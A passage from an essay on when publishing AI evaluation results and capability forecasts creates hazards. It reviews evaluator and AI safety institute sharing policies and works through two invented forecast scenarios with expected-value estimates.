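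These precautions may not have achieved much. Anyone can tell which company made a model from its name, and if Roose is right, OpenAI and Anthropic competed over their scores anyway. But METR's timing limits the hazard, because by the time it publishes a score, competitors can usually buy access to the model and test it themselves.

ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* also says that, as a general rule, the team should impose risks on society only when the risks are small compared with those that AI developers impose and the benefits are proportionate. The first condition is a weak safeguard because it allows an evaluator to take larger risks as developers become more reckless. The second is more useful because it compares the added hazard with the benefit.

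AI companies face a harder choice about what to publish when they test a model before releasing it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warns that test results could prompt investment in new weapons programs, or lead a competitor to neglect safety to catch up. It suggests that a developer could tell other developers when a model has passed certain thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The thresholds would be high so that the reports gave little detail, and the developer would share more only once it released the model.

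This would hide how the model works and its exact capabilities, but it would still create demonstration hazard because competitors would learn that someone had reached the threshold. The main protection is that a single threshold gives them much less information than a table of scores. Waiting until release also works better for test results than for forecasts, because customers and regulators can still use a test result after the launch, while a forecast of the same capability would come too late to help anyone prepare.

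Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes three categories of information for the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The institutes would share testing standards and definitions of AI incidents with other countries' institutes by default. They would not normally share results from unreleased models or details of how companies build their models, except perhaps with a close ally. They would decide case by case whether to share capability forecasts and risk estimates, which fall between the other two categories.

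Thurnherr is cautious because an estimate of how someone could misuse a future model might give a malicious reader a motive to steal it. She also warns that leaked test results could point competitors to research directions they had not thought promising. Forecasts based on such results could do the same. Her proposal covers sharing among governments, where a leak is only a possibility. A forecaster who publishes has to assume that every competitor will read the forecast, and so has a stronger reason to leave out sensitive details.

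### Two invented forecasts

Suppose an analyst extends the trend in public benchmark scores and predicts that AI agents will complete month-long software projects by early 2028. An employee of a leading AI company wants to predict the same capability for mid-2027, based on a new training method that the company has not used in any released product. The employee's draft forecast explains how the method works.

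| Question | The analyst's extrapolation | The employee's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone shown the capability? | Only for tasks of about a week | Perhaps inside the company, where outsiders can't check |
| Are the data public? | Yes | No |
| Does it name a route? | No | Yes, a method that competitors may not know |
| Who is near an investment threshold? | Some late entrants and investors | The same groups, and rivals unsure which method to try |
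| Who gains from the warning? | Governments and the public | The same groups, but few of them need the method |

The analyst should probably publish. Competitors could draw the same trend line themselves, so the main hazard is that an investor who had not done so sees the forecast and spends more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the forecast leads to a lasting 1% increase in the computing power used for training. If that computing power grows fourfold a year, the increase would make later models arrive about 2.6 days sooner, so the expected loss is about six hours. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the forecast leads governments to start preparing three months earlier. The expected gain would be nearly a day.

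These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the result. If the chance of the extra spending were 50%, the expected loss would be 1.3 days and the analyst would do better not to publish. The analyst can improve the balance of benefit against hazard by giving a range of dates and explaining that the scores come mostly from software tasks, since an investor near the threshold might otherwise treat the line as stronger evidence than it is.

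The employee's draft is more dangerous than the analyst's because it includes the method. If there is a 30% chance that a rival adopts the method and saves six months of research, the rival gains 55 days on average. Even if only a tenth of that gain carries over to AI progress as a whole, the world has five and a half fewer days to prepare. Its warning is also more valuable than the analyst's, because the employee has better evidence. If the warning has a 5% chance of leading governments to prepare three months earlier, the expected gain is about four and a half days, which is not quite enough to justify publishing the draft.

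The employee can keep most of the benefit by publishing the date without the method and showing the evidence to a government institute in confidence. Officials could then check the claim and tell the public whether they find it credible. Some hazard would remain, because rivals would take an insider's date seriously and might look for the reason behind it. If there were a 10% chance that this led to a lasting 3% increase in training compute, the expected loss would be about 0.8 days, still well below the gain.

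The answer could change within months if another company publishes the same method. Rivals would then learn little more from the employee's explanation, so the employee could publish it in full and let outside researchers check the forecast.
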